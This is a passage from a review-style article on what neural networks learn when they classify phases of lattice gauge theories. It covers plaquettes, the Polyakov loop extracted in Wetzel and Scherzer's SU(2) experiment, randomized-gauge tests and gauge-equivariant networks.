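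Two-link products can work because a plaquette is satisfied exactly when σ₁σ₂ = σ₃σ₄. The sum σ₁σ₂ + σ₃σ₄ is +2 or −2 for a satisfied plaquette and 0 for a violated one. It averages to zero in both cases, so a network has to use the sum's magnitude and ignore its sign, which requires a non-linear step. The network of Suresh and colleagues had such a step, a normalization inside its layers, and without it accuracy was 50%. They suggest this normalization as a possible reason why the results varied, since their analysis of the weights leaves it out. A list of the products a network uses can therefore be misleading, because a network that combines two-link products non-linearly may still be computing the plaquette.

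### A crossover, not a transition

These experiments compare ground states with excited configurations. The two-dimensional theory has no phase transition at temperatures in between, so it is not obvious what a classifier should detect there.

Arnold and Schäfer calculated the best possible classifier for a 28 × 28 lattice, with training data only from the lowest and highest temperatures, 0.05 J and 5 J. As in the Ising magnet, its average output follows the probability that the system is in a ground state. In the gauge theory this probability has a simple form. Each violated plaquette raises the energy by 2J, and violations come in pairs. Adding up the Boltzmann factors for 0, 2, 4 and more violations gives approximately

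P(ground state) ≈ 1/cosh(N e^(−2J/T))

where N is the number of plaquettes. The probability falls to one half at T = 0.38 J on a 16 × 16 lattice, 0.31 J on a 28 × 28 lattice and 0.15 J on a 1,000 × 1,000 lattice. The best classifier therefore marks the temperature at which the first violated plaquettes appear.

The same behaviour, which put the transition in the wrong place in the magnet, gives the right answer here because physicists define the gauge theory's crossover temperature by the first violated plaquette. *Topological Order and Quantum Criticality* (2009) puts this temperature at about 2J/ln N, so it falls slowly towards zero as the lattice grows. *A Rényi entropy perspective on topological order in classical toric code models* (2015) confirms in simulations that the topological order of finite lattices vanishes at a crossover, and notes that in an infinite system no such order survives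 above zero temperature. The "topological phase" that classifiers recognise in two dimensions is therefore a property of finite lattices, which are likely to contain no violations at low temperature.

The heat capacity comes from plaquettes that flip almost independently. It peaks at about 0.83 J on any large lattice, but this peak does not mark the crossover. Arnold and Schäfer found that networks with limited capacity place the change near the peak.

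In *Unsupervised identification of topological order using predictive models*, Greplova, Valenti and colleagues (2019) trained convolutional networks to predict the inverse temperature of gauge-theory snapshots. They used lattices between 4 and 28 sites wide, with 200,000 snapshots from 100 temperatures. The point where the prediction changed most abruptly shifted with the logarithm of the lattice width, as expected for the crossover. They then predicted the temperature without a network by looking up the most likely temperature for each snapshot's energy in a histogram of the training data. This reproduced the network's behaviour, and they concluded that the network had learned the distribution of energies. Arnold and Schäfer later showed that the histogram method coincides with the best possible predictor. Because the comparison uses averages at each temperature, it does not prove that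 the network computed the energy of every snapshot, but it gives no sign that the network used anything else.

Learning by confusion works less well here. Greplova and colleagues obtained a distorted W-shaped curve that was hard to interpret. Arnold and Schäfer found the same distortion for the best possible classifier, so better training would not have helped.

### Larger loops in three dimensions

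In three dimensions the Ising gauge theory has a true phase transition at J/T ≈ 0.76. Large Wilson loops follow the perimeter law on the cold, deconfined side and the area law on the hot, confined side. *Topological order in a 3D toric code at finite temperature* (2008) shows that topological entropy, a non-local quantity, captures this transition, whereas the winding loops vanish at any temperature above zero and are not a straightforward order parameter.

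Zhang and colleagues studied how a network that receives only small loops can recognise a transition that physicists define by large ones. They simulated a lattice 12 sites wide at J/T = 0.83 and J/T = 0.68, with a weak extra term that favoured positive links equally in both classes. Their network had one hidden layer and took plaquette products as input instead of the links. After training, many hidden units contributed to the output, so the network did not simply add up the plaquettes.

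To find out what the network did compute, they gradually moved the non-linear part of the calculation into its input. They added the product of two plaquettes as a new input when the pair had a strong joint effect on the output, then continued training. Meanwhile, they reduced the number of hidden units and removed products that contributed little. In the end, three hidden units were enough. The remaining products combined only neighbouring plaquettes. Each is the Wilson loop around two plaquettes, and these loops had larger weights than the single plaquettes.

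Zhang and colleagues regard this as a rudimentary but physically sound criterion for deconfinement. But the network could not have discovered gauge invariance, because its inputs were already gauge-invariant. They considered products of only two plaquettes, and two loop sizes are too few to distinguish an area law from a perimeter law.

Nor does the task require larger loops. The Boltzmann weights of the two classes differ only in the coupling, so the best possible log-odds for "deconfined" are

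ξ = (0.83 − 0.68) Σ W_p + constant

where W_p is the product of the links around plaquette p. This is a plain sum over the inputs, which a single hidden unit could compute. One possible explanation for the larger loops is that Zhang and colleagues normalized the inputs. If this step removed differences in the average plaquette between snapshots, the network had to use correlations between plaquettes instead. Neighbouring plaquettes are correlated, since in three dimensions one reversed link violates all four plaquettes around it. If the normalization left the average intact, the larger loops probably reflect how the network was built and trained more than what the classification needs.

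Networks designed to return formulas could test this, but so far they are limited to small patches. The latest version of TetrisCNN, described in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, still handles only local products, and its developers name non-local products as the next step.

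## Did networks rediscover the Polyakov loop?

The networks trained on the Ising gauge theory relied on plaquettes, which are local. In 2017, Wetzel and Scherzer trained a network on SU(2) gauge theory using only snapshots and phase labels, and extracted from it the correct formula for the Polyakov loop, a non-local order parameter. However, the network's design allowed almost no other formula.

### The SU(2) experiment

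Before training a classifier on their 2 × 8 × 8 × 8 lattice, Wetzel and Scherzer looked for a transition without labels. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the inputs that vary most across the data. The size of the two leading sums and how accurately these sums reproduced the snapshots both pointed to a transition between β = 1.8 and β = 2.2, but neither sum was correlated with the Polyakov loop.

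They then trained the correlation-probing network from their Ising experiment on confined snapshots from couplings around 1.1 and deconfined ones from around 3.4, and again shrank the receptive field until the loss rose:

| Receptive field (time × space) | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 × 8 × 8 | 0.00010 | 0.00026 |
| 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 0.00008 | 0.00020 |
| 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 0.662 | 0.948 |
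| Guessing | 0.693 | 0.693 |

A 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 patch is a column, a single point in space at both times. Columns were enough to classify the snapshots almost perfectly, but the single-site network did worse than guessing on new snapshots, which suggests that it had fitted chance patterns in its training data.

### Reading the formula

A column holds 32 numbers, four for each of its eight links. Wetzel and Scherzer found that the column network worked just as well without hidden layers after the averaging step. The log-odds of this simplified network are the average of some function f over the lattice's 512 columns, times a weight, plus a constant.

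To find f, they cut every snapshot into its 512 columns and trained a new network to classify single columns. They then fitted polynomials to the log-odds of this network, and a polynomial of degree two fitted best. With 32 variables it has 561 terms: a constant, 32 single variables and 528 squares and products. Four coefficients were far larger than the rest:

| Term | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| a₀a₁ | +7.38 |
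| b₀b₁ | −7.23 |
| c₀c₁ | −7.30 |
| d₀d₁ | −7.46 |
| next largest terms | about 0.3 in size |

Here a, b, c and d describe the time links, and the subscripts denote the two time slices. The four large coefficients differ from one another by less than 0.3, so Wetzel and Scherzer treat the differences as fitting errors. With equal coefficients, the polynomial is

f ≈ 7.3 (a₀a₁ − b₀b₁ − c₀c₁ − d₀d₁)

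The bracket is half the trace of the product of the two time links, so f is proportional to the Polyakov loop at that point in space. Averaging this loop over all columns gives the Polyakov loop of the whole snapshot.

This formula describes the new network, which took only single columns as input. Wetzel and Scherzer also analysed the original network by copying its trained weights into a network that takes one column as input and fitting a polynomial to the output. The four large coefficients were −26.8, +26.6, +27.7 and +27.9, and the next largest that they list was −2.5. The last part of the original network multiplied the average by −0.71, which reverses all four signs and gives the same pattern as before. The unwanted terms are about 9% of the size of the main ones, compared with 4% in the first fit, but both networks compute the same thing.

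### What a column contains

Gauge symmetry explains why these networks could hardly have found anything else. This follows from Wetzel and Scherzer's setup, although they do not make the argument themselves.

A column contains two time links and six space links. The time links join its two sites in both directions and form a closed loop around the periodic lattice, which is the Polyakov loop. Each space link leads to a different site outside the column. A plaquette would need at least one link that starts at a neighbouring point in space, and the column has none. According to *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025), plaquettes and Polyakov loops are enough to build every Wilson loop on a lattice. Since the column has no complete plaquette, only the Polyakov loop is left.

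One can also check this directly. A random gauge transformation at the far end of a space link turns that link into a uniformly random matrix. Since the six far ends are all different, the six space links are independent noise at every coupling. The gauge transformations at the two sites of the column randomize the time links too, preserving only the trace of their product. Averaging f over gauge copies therefore leaves a function of a single number, the Polyakov loop L(x), and cannot increase the expected loss.

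The same argument explains the failure of the single-site network. The four links that start at a site end at four different sites, so the network receives four independent random matrices from each patch, whatever the coupling. The average over all patches therefore has the same mean in both phases. Only its fluctuations can depend on the phase, and one number per snapshot gives little information about them. The simulations started with every link equal to the unit matrix. The single-site network could have used any trace of this starting gauge left in the snapshots, so its poor performance suggests that the gauge was thoroughly random.

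So the jump in the loss between single sites and columns occurs when the receptive field first contains a closed loop. The regression also had little freedom, because only one combination of degree-two polynomials in the 32 variables is gauge-invariant and not constant. That combination is the trace that Wetzel and Scherzer found, and training determined its overall size.

The experiment does establish two things that its design did not guarantee. The nearly equal coefficients show that training brought the network close to gauge invariance, although nothing in its architecture prevented strong gauge dependence. The function f also turned out to be nearly linear in L(x), though it could have been more complicated, for example by depending on the square of L(x).

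*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, lists the Polyakov loop among the formulas extracted by reducing a network's capacity until its performance drops. This describes the procedure fairly, but the reduction also removed the main alternatives to the Polyakov loop, so the result doesn't show that a less restricted network would have learned the loop instead of one of them.

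### The full lattice also contains plaquettes

With the full 2 × 8 × 8 × 8 receptive field, the network can use plaquettes and larger Wilson loops. Plaquettes alone separate the two classes easily. Half the trace of a plaquette averages about β/4 = 0.28 at β = 1.1 and about 1 − 3/(4β) = 0.78 at β = 3.4, by the standard approximations for strong and weak coupling respectively. Each snapshot has 6,144 plaquettes, so their average fluctuates by less than 0.01. The best possible classifier for equilibrium data would use the sum of all plaquettes, which corresponds to the energy here.

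Wetzel and Scherzer plotted the full network's log-odds against the Polyakov loop and found a correlation. For the Ising networks, they had plotted the log-odds against both the magnetization and the energy, but here they show only the plot against the Polyakov loop. The average Polyakov loop and the average plaquette both rise with the coupling, so a network that computed the average plaquette would also produce log-odds that correlate with the Polyakov loop across snapshots from many couplings.

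How much the plot proves depends on how tight the correlation is, and the paper calls it "strong" in one place and "perfect" in another. Near the transition, the Polyakov loop of such a small lattice varies widely between snapshots at the same coupling, while the average plaquette varies little. Plaquettes could therefore hardly explain points that lay exactly on a curve, but a looser correlation would fit either explanation. The full network put the transition at β = 1.97 ± 0.10 and the column network at 1.99 ± 0.10, but these estimates do not help to decide, because a network that used plaquettes could have given a similar value.

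One good reason to expect the full network to use the Polyakov loop anyway is that, on a lattice with only two time slices, the loop is a product of two links, while a plaquette is a product of four. Training probably produces the simpler product first, and once the loss is close to zero, further training does little to make the network learn another. This advantage would disappear on a lattice with four time slices, where both products have four factors.

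### Only one sign of the loop

The formula for the Ising network contained the absolute value of the magnetization, but the formula for the SU(2) network has no absolute value. Its log-odds are

ξ ≈ wL + b

where L is now the average Polyakov loop of the snapshot and w is positive. The order parameter of the theory, however, is |L|.

The difference comes from the simulations. They started with all links equal to the unit matrix, which gives every Polyakov loop its largest positive value, 2. At large β, a simulation very rarely crosses from positive to negative L, so L stayed positive in the deconfined snapshots. Wetzel and Scherzer acknowledge that their simulations did not fully explore the possible states, and they mention this as a source of error in the position of the transition. A direct calculation from the snapshots put the transition at β = 1.880 ± 0.025.

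The formula also implies that the network would misclassify the missing half of the deconfined phase. Suppose its log-odds of deconfinement are −5 for a confined snapshot with L = 0 and +5 for a typical deconfined snapshot. Multiplying all time links in one time slice of the deconfined snapshot by −1 gives an equally probable deconfined snapshot with the opposite L. Its log-odds would be −15, so the network would assign it a higher probability of being confined than it assigns to the truly confined snapshot.

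This operation leaves every plaquette unchanged, so it could also have shown what the full network uses. The output would stay the same if the network relied on plaquettes, but would change from deconfined to confined if it computed wL + b.

The one-sided data also made the task easier. If both signs had been equally common, the center symmetry would have made the average of L zero in both phases. No product of two links would then have had different averages in the two phases. The simplest useful quantities would have been products of four links, such as plaquettes or pairs of neighbouring Polyakov loops. The column network would have needed to use the size of L or the spread of the local values L(x).

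The missing sign may also explain why principal component analysis detected the transition. The method uses only the averages of the inputs and of products of two inputs. On this lattice, the only products of two different links that do not average to zero over gauge transformations are those that make up the Polyakov loop, and with one-sided data their averages grow in the deconfined phase. The principal components are weighted sums of single links, which gauge transformations scramble, so they cannot track the Polyakov loop from snapshot to snapshot.

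### The Polyakov loop as a training target

In 2020, Boyda and colleagues trained networks to predict the value of the Polyakov loop instead of the phase. For each lattice, all 9,000 training snapshots came from a single coupling, β = 4 for SU(2) and β = 10 for SU(3).

These couplings are unphysical because they make the simulated box far too small. At β = 4 the lattice spacing is about 0.0016 femtometres, so a lattice would need at least 300 sites in each direction to reach the distances at which confinement sets in, but the lattices used had 8, 16 or 32. The training data therefore contained no confined snapshots and none from near the transition.

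Boyda and colleagues then applied the trained networks to 100 snapshots at each of many smaller couplings. For both groups, and for lattices with two and four time slices, the predicted Polyakov loop agreed with the simulated one within statistical errors across the whole transition.

This transfer is good evidence that the networks computed the Polyakov loop itself. A phase classifier can use anything that changes with the coupling, but every training snapshot here had the same coupling, so a quantity that only tracks the coupling would not have helped. The Polyakov loop is the same function of the links at every coupling, so a network that learned it at β = 4 can apply it at other couplings.

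The architecture again helped the network find the Polyakov loop. For two time slices, the filters covered a single column, as in Wetzel and Scherzer's network. Boyda and colleagues state that the shape of the filters determines which observable a network can extract. For four time slices, they added a second convolutional layer so that the network could multiply four links. They also found it essential to train on data from different vacuum sectors, which for SU(2) are the two signs of the loop, whereas Wetzel and Scherzer's deconfined data contained only one sign.

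To test gauge invariance, Boyda and colleagues took 100 SU(2) snapshots at β = 2.5 on a 16³ × 4 lattice and applied several random gauge transformations to each. The predicted order parameter did not change beyond its uncertainty. Such a test is informative only if it compares each snapshot with its own transformed versions, because the simulation already leaves each snapshot in a random gauge. Even a strongly gauge-dependent network would give almost the same average over many snapshots before and after the transformation.

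Gerasimeniuk, Chernodub and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in different phases of the SU(2) theory in a follow-up paper, *Applying machine learning methods to prediction problems of lattice observables*, and got the same result. They trained on equal numbers of snapshots from each vacuum sector and also plotted predictions for individual SU(3) snapshots. Accurate individual predictions are evidence of gauge invariance because the true Polyakov loop does not depend on the gauge. If a network reproduces it for every snapshot, its predictions can vary with the gauge only within their margin of error.

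These experiments show that an ordinary convolutional network can learn a gauge-invariant function from raw links. Because the Polyakov loop was the training target, they do not show whether a network would learn it without that target.

### Monopoles in compact electrodynamics

Other studies build the physics into the network's input. *Topological defects and confinement with machine learning* (Chernodub, Erbin and colleagues, 2020) studied compact electrodynamics, a gauge theory whose link variables are angles, on a lattice with two space directions and one time direction. In this theory, magnetic monopoles confine electric charges. To find the monopoles, one shifts each plaquette angle into the range from −π to π, then adds up the angles on the six faces of each small cube. The sum is a whole multiple of 2π, and that multiple is the monopole charge in the cube. At low temperature monopoles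 and antimonopoles move independently and cause confinement, which ends at high temperature because they bind into neutral pairs.

The network received only a three-dimensional map of the charges, with +1, −1 or 0 in each cube. The charges are gauge-invariant, so the network's predictions could not depend on the gauge. It learned to predict the phase, the Polyakov loop, the monopole density and several other quantities from lattices of size 4 × 16². It identified the phase correctly in 94.6% of new snapshots of this size.

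Chernodub and colleagues then applied it to larger lattices. The table compares the critical coupling from the true Polyakov loop with the coupling at which the network assigned half of the snapshots to each phase. They tried two thresholds for the probability above which a snapshot counts as deconfined:

| Lattice (time × space) | True value | Network, threshold 0.5 | Network, threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
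| 4 × 16² | 1.81 | 1.84 | 1.91 |
| 4 × 32² | 1.93 | 1.98 | 2.08 |
| 8 × 16² | 2.10 | 1.94 | 2.05 |
| 8 × 32² | 2.29 | 2.08 | 2.21 |

The errors are at most about 10%. The higher threshold works better on the lattices with eight time slices, but Chernodub and colleagues chose it because it gave accurate critical values, so the choice required knowing the correct values for at least some lattices.

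With the usual threshold of 0.5, the network's estimate tracks the effect of lattice width quite well. Doubling the width of the smallest lattice raises the true value by 0.12 and the estimate by 0.14. Doubling the number of time slices, however, raises the true value by 0.29 but the estimate by only 0.10. Even the agreement on width may come partly from the architecture, which keeps only each filter's strongest response across the lattice. A wider lattice has more places where a strong response can occur, and this alone could shift the estimate.

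The network predicted the monopole density well on all lattices. Its predictions of the Polyakov loop were much worse on the larger ones, where the predicted curve became nearly straight and no longer showed a clear transition. The network could therefore locate the transition fairly well without predicting the Polyakov loop accurately. Chernodub and colleagues leave analysing the network's weights for later work, so it remains open whether the network detects bound pairs or relies mostly on the number of monopoles.

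*Machine learning approaches to the QCD transition* (2021) calculates the order parameter, the Polyakov loop, at every point in space and gives the resulting map to a network that learns without phase labels. The method can reveal patterns in the map, but it cannot rediscover the Polyakov loop, because the loop is already the input.

### Later work on gauge-theory phases

More recent studies suggest that the Polyakov loop is not always the most revealing quantity. In *Topological data analysis of the deconfinement transition in SU(3) lattice gauge theory*, Spitz, Urban and Pawlowski (2024) counted the connected regions, holes and enclosed volumes that appear where a chosen quantity lies below a cutoff, and tracked these counts as the cutoff rose. They did not train a network. On a 32³ × 12 lattice, the counts for the electric and magnetic energy densities, which come from plaquettes, changed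 clearly around the transition at β ≈ 6.2. The counts based on local Polyakov loops barely responded, although they had responded in an earlier study of SU(2).

The average Polyakov loop becomes non-zero at the SU(3) transition, so it remains a valid order parameter. But a classifier that looks for local patterns might well get more information from the plaquettes. With twelve time slices, the Polyakov loop is also a product of twelve matrices, which is much harder to learn from raw links than the two-link product in Wetzel and Scherzer's experiment.

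*Topological Data Analysis of Abelian Magnetic Monopoles in Gauge Theories* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to loops of magnetic current in compact electrodynamics. It reproduces the known critical coupling and extends the method to SU(3), where defining the monopoles requires fixing a particular gauge. As in the study by Chernodub and colleagues, the researchers chose in advance which objects to analyze.

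Some groups now use networks to represent the quantum state of a gauge theory rather than to classify snapshots. In *Deep learning lattice gauge theories* (2024), Apte, Ashmore and colleagues calculated ground states in two space dimensions for theories whose links take N values, including the Ising case N = 2, and used these to study the confinement transition. Their networks are gauge-invariant by construction, so the symmetry does not have to be learned in training.

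*Autonomous phase discovery* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the least guided search so far. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The program trains the autoencoder on ground states from a small region of parameter space, then changes the physical model's parameters to find states whose compressed descriptions differ from those it has already seen. On a 2 × 3 lattice of the quantum Ising gauge theory, the search crossed the boundary between the confined and deconfined phases in both directions, without phase labels.

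Wetzel and Scherzer had considered autoencoders unsuitable for gauge theories because an autoencoder would have to reconstruct link matrices that are not unique. The new search avoids this problem by replacing the single snapshot with the complete ground-state wavefunction, which can give all gauge copies equal weight. This is feasible only for very small lattices. The search also does not produce a formula like the one from the SU(2) experiment, so a physicist would still have to work out which observable distinguishes the phases it finds.

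## Can a network be accurate without respecting gauge symmetry?

In the cold phase of the Ising magnet, almost all spins point the same way, so a network might succeed only because the order is obvious. To rule this out, Morishita and Todo hid the order (*Randomized-gauge test for machine learning of Ising model order parameter*, 2021). They drew a random sign ηᵢ for each site and multiplied every snapshot by this pattern, so the spin sᵢ became s′ᵢ = ηᵢsᵢ. A cold snapshot then looks like noise. The physics is unchanged, but the order parameter is now (1/N) Σ ηᵢs′ᵢ and the energy is −J Σ ηᵢηⱼs′ᵢs′ⱼ.

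Morishita and Todo scramble every snapshot in the training and test data with the same pattern. They call this a gauge transformation, but it is a fixed relabelling, whereas in a lattice gauge theory each snapshot has its own random choice of signs. A network can store one pattern in its weights and be accurate on all data scrambled by it, yet it would fail on snapshots scrambled by a different pattern.

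### One frozen pattern

The task was to name the temperature of a snapshot, as in the experiments of Kashiwa and colleagues. Morishita and Todo simulated a 64 × 64 lattice at nine values of J/T from 0.05 to 0.45 and trained on 2,000 snapshots of each. Only the last value lies in the magnetized phase. They left out colder snapshots because these would be almost exact copies of the pattern. They trained each type of network 1,000 times, with new patterns and new initial weights, and obtained these average accuracies:

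| Training and test data | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Plain snapshots | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| One random pattern | 21.5% | 94.2% |
| Two random patterns, half the data each | 18.6% | 89.4% |

Guessing would give 11.1%. The best possible accuracy with plain snapshots or a single pattern is 99.2%.

The fully connected network's accuracy should be nearly the same in the first and second rows. This network has a separate weight for every site, and multiplying each of these weights by the sign ηᵢ turns a network for plain snapshots into an equally good one for scrambled snapshots. The random initial weights are as likely to be negative as positive, and the training algorithm treats both signs alike, so training on scrambled data is statistically the same as training on plain data. The difference of 0.2 percentage points must be chance.

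The weights are more informative than the accuracy. The network had three hidden units, and in successful runs two of them computed the order parameter with opposite signs. Morishita and Todo subtracted one of these units' weights from the other's and took the sign of each difference. In more than 75% of the runs, this reproduced all 4,096 signs of the pattern, apart from an overall sign that the magnet's symmetry leaves open. Nearly all the training snapshots are hot and none shows the pattern clearly, so the network must have combined many of them to find it. The result is also better evidence than a plot of a hidden unit against the magnetization, which does not show the individual weights. In some of the remaining runs, about half of the signs were wrong and the hidden units did not follow the order parameter either.

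The convolutional network's filters are the same everywhere on the lattice, so they cannot absorb the pattern. The next layer can, because it has a separate weight for each filter at each position. With plain snapshots, the filters responded to blocks of four spins, and the next layer gave all positions weights of the same sign. With scrambled snapshots, only two of the four entries in each filter were appreciably different from zero, so each filter compared one pair of neighbours. The sign of the weight at each position showed whether equal or opposite spins give low energy there. From the filters and these weights, Morishita and Todo recovered the products ηᵢηⱼ for all neighbouring pairs without error in over 90% of the runs. In the runs with many errors, the filters compared only horizontal or only vertical pairs.

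A network that averages its filters over the lattice, like Wetzel and Scherzer's, has no position-dependent weights and would detect almost nothing in these snapshots. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* recommends this averaging because it preserves translation symmetry, and reports that networks with this symmetry did better on three tasks in a theory of a complex-valued field. The opposite advice applies to these snapshots, because the frozen pattern makes every position on the lattice different.

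### Many patterns

In the two-pattern case, Morishita and Todo scrambled half of the snapshots with one pattern and half with the other. The weights then followed the sum of the two patterns, with a correlation close to 1 in successful runs. This sum is ±2 where the patterns agree and 0 where they disagree, so the fully connected network used only the sites where they agree, and the convolutional network used only the neighbouring pairs for which they agree. Each network therefore used about half of the lattice, which explains the lower accuracy.

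The task is hardly more difficult than before. One could calculate a snapshot's energy under each pattern and keep the lower value, since the wrong pattern gives an energy close to zero. The accuracy should then stay close to 99.2%. The trained networks instead use a single weighted sum that is a compromise between the patterns.

This compromise gets worse as the number of patterns grows. Suppose the data contain K random patterns in equal numbers and the weights of a hidden unit are the average of all K. At each site this average typically has a size of 1/√K, and its correlation with any one of the patterns is also 1/√K, or 0.71 for two patterns and 0.1 for a hundred. For a perfectly ordered snapshot, the weighted sum over N sites is about N/K in size. For a completely random snapshot it is about √(N/K). The ordered snapshot therefore stands out by a factor of

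(N/K) / √(N/K) = √(N/K).

On a 64 × 64 lattice, this factor is 64 for one pattern, 45 for two and 6.4 for a hundred. With 4,096 patterns, as many as there are sites, it is 1, and the ordered snapshot cannot be distinguished from the noise.

In a well-mixed simulation of a gauge theory, almost every snapshot has its own pattern, so K is about as large as the number of training snapshots. A new snapshot also has a pattern that is not in the training data, so even a sum that fits the training data is useless for classifying it. This agrees with the failure of Carrasquilla and Melko's fully connected network on the Ising gauge theory. A network can be accurate with a gauge-dependent sum only if the data contain few gauge copies.

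### Predicting Wilson loops

Non-linear networks can do better than a weighted sum, and Favoni and colleagues measured how much better. They compared ordinary convolutional networks with gauge-equivariant ones, whose hidden values change in a fixed, known way under a gauge transformation. The task was to predict Wilson loops rather than classify phases. For loops of four sizes, the networks predicted the average over a snapshot of SU(2) gauge theory in two dimensions. The training data were 10,000 snapshots of an 8 × 8 lattice at couplings β from 0.1 to 6, and the test lattices were up to 64 sites wide.

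Favoni and colleagues gave the ordinary networks every chance. They trained 2,680 of them, with up to about 100,000 adjustable parameters, and supplied the plaquette matrices as input along with the links. This table shows mean squared errors on the 8 × 8 lattice. Each is the median of ten training runs for the design that did best:

| Loop | Variance of the true values | Ordinary networks | Equivariant networks |
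|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 6.0 × 10⁻² | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 × 2 | 4.5 × 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 × 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻² | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 × 4 | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

A network that always predicts the mean has an error equal to the variance, so the ordinary networks learned nothing about 4 × 4 loops. They did well on the 1 × 1 loop only because it was part of their input. When they were given only the links, their lowest error on that loop was 1.9 × 10⁻², about a third of the variance. The equivariant network with the lowest error on 1 × 2 loops had only 35 parameters.

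The ordinary networks seem to do much better on larger lattices. For the 1 × 2 loop, one of the best designs had an error of 2.1 × 10⁻³ on the 8 × 8 lattice, and errors of 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ on lattices 16, 32 and 64 sites wide. Favoni and colleagues suggest that averaging over more sites reduces the fluctuations of the predictions.

The numbers also fit the more specific explanation that these networks estimated the coupling instead of measuring the loops. In two dimensions, a loop around A plaquettes has the average value w^A, where w is the average plaquette at the same coupling. A network that receives the plaquettes can average them and square the result. This gives the typical value of the 1 × 2 loop at the snapshot's coupling, but misses most of the individual snapshot's deviation from that value. The variance of this deviation is inversely proportional to the number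 of sites, so the error should fall by a factor of four whenever the lattice width doubles. It fell by factors of 3.9 and 4.0 in the first two doublings and 3.1 in the last.

The failure on 4 × 4 loops is also consistent with this explanation. Even at β = 6, where w is 0.76, the average of such a loop is w¹⁶, or 0.013. On a small lattice this is much smaller than the random variation between snapshots, so knowing the coupling barely helps to predict the loop. If this explanation is right, a network can predict a Wilson loop quite accurately on a large lattice without computing it. Boyda and colleagues excluded this possibility for the Polyakov loop by training at a single coupling.

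### How equivariant layers build larger loops

The networks of Favoni and colleagues start with the plaquette matrix W at each site x. A gauge transformation turns W into Ω(x) W Ω(x)†, and it changes the product of link matrices along any closed path from x in the same way. Two matrices of this kind from the same site can be added or multiplied, and the result follows the same rule. Matrices from different sites cannot be combined directly, because each changes with the Ω of its own site.

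A convolutional layer solves this problem by transporting the matrix W from the neighbouring site y to x. It multiplies W on the left by U, the link from x to y, and on the right by the inverse link U†, which gives U W U†. The path now runs from x to y, around the loop at y, and back to x, so a gauge transformation changes the product only through Ω(x). A second type of layer, the bilinear layer, multiplies pairs of matrices at the same site.

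These two operations are enough to make a 1 × 2 loop. Let y be the site to the right of x. The transported path runs from x to y, anticlockwise around the right-hand plaquette back to y, and then to x. The path around the left-hand plaquette runs from x to y, then up, left and down to x. When we multiply the two matrices in this order, the first path's return from y to x cancels the second path's step from x to y. The right-hand plaquette's last step, down to y, then cancels the left-hand plaquette's step up from y. The remaining path goes around both plaquettes.

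The largest possible area doubles with every such pair of layers, so a 4 × 4 loop takes four pairs. The layers form weighted sums of many loops, and training adjusts the weights. Favoni and colleagues counted 16,725 different loops, up to 34 links long, that their largest network for the 2 × 2 task could form.

### Accurate on average, wrong on rare copies

Favoni and colleagues then tested whether their best ordinary network for the 1 × 2 loop was gauge-invariant. They applied 200 random gauge transformations to each test snapshot, which shifted the predictions by up to 16%. They then used gradient descent to adjust the matrices Ω(x) and push the prediction as far up or down as possible without changing the physical state the snapshot represented. This shifted the predictions by up to 79%. The equivariant network's predictions changed by about one part in a million, which is rounding error.

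Each gauge copy of a configuration is equally probable, but the copies on which the network performs worst make up such a small part of the orbit that a simulation almost never produces one. A network can therefore be accurate on every test set that anyone is likely to generate and still be far from gauge-invariant. This is consistent with the theorem that averaging over gauge copies lowers the loss, because the theorem concerns the expected loss, and errors on so few copies add almost nothing to it.

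Random gauge transformations can thus make a network look more invariant than it is, and Favoni and colleagues direct this criticism at the test that Boyda and colleagues used. The criticism matters less for predictions on simulated data, where the typical error is most important. A claim that a network computes a particular Wilson loop requires the stronger test, because a Wilson loop doesn't change under any gauge transformation, even an unusual one.

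### Three ways to remove gauge dependence

The simplest remedy is to add random gauge copies of the snapshots to the training data. This can be used with any type of network and does not limit which gauge-invariant quantity the network can compute. Each new pattern weakens the gauge-dependent sums, as in the scrambled magnets, until they are useless. However, the copies do not provide a replacement for those sums, so a network that cannot find a suitable product of links can only guess.

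Adding gauge-transformed copies to the training data may also help little when the data come from a long simulation, because the simulation already produces each snapshot in a random gauge. Favoni and colleagues trained ordinary networks on 10,000 such snapshots, and the networks' outputs still changed strongly under the worst gauge transformations. Favoni and colleagues used additional gauge copies only for testing, so their experiment does not show how much training on them would have helped.

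Gauge copies have one advantage for interpreting the network. Because any invariance comes from training, it is informative to measure how close the network came to it, as with the nearly equal coefficients in Wetzel and Scherzer's SU(2) experiment.

A second remedy is to replace the links with gauge-invariant inputs. Rayat and Chern do this with a graph neural network, in which each lattice site repeatedly combines its own values with those of its neighbours. Each site starts with the values of the four plaquettes around it, and all sites share the values of the two winding loops. They used the network to predict the energy and density of electrons that hop on a 20 × 20 lattice in a fixed gauge field. Links were either ±1 or complex phases. The predictions accounted for 97% to 99% of the variance in new configurations.

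The electrons spread over many sites, so their energy depends on loops of many sizes. When the links are numbers, a large loop is a product of plaquettes, so the network can in principle construct every loop it needs. Rayat and Chern argue that the network also needs less data because it doesn't have to learn the symmetry, but they did not train a network on raw links for comparison.

A network with gauge-invariant inputs can only produce gauge-invariant outputs, so it can't directly predict a quantity that changes with the gauge. Rayat and Chern needed to predict such a quantity, the forces on individual links. They had the network compute an energy and then took its derivative with respect to the links. The resulting forces explained more than 99% of the variance in the exact forces.

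When the links carry matrices, the traces of plaquettes are not enough as inputs. Rayat and Chern think the third remedy, equivariant layers, is probably essential for these theories, because a complete list of invariant inputs would be impractical.

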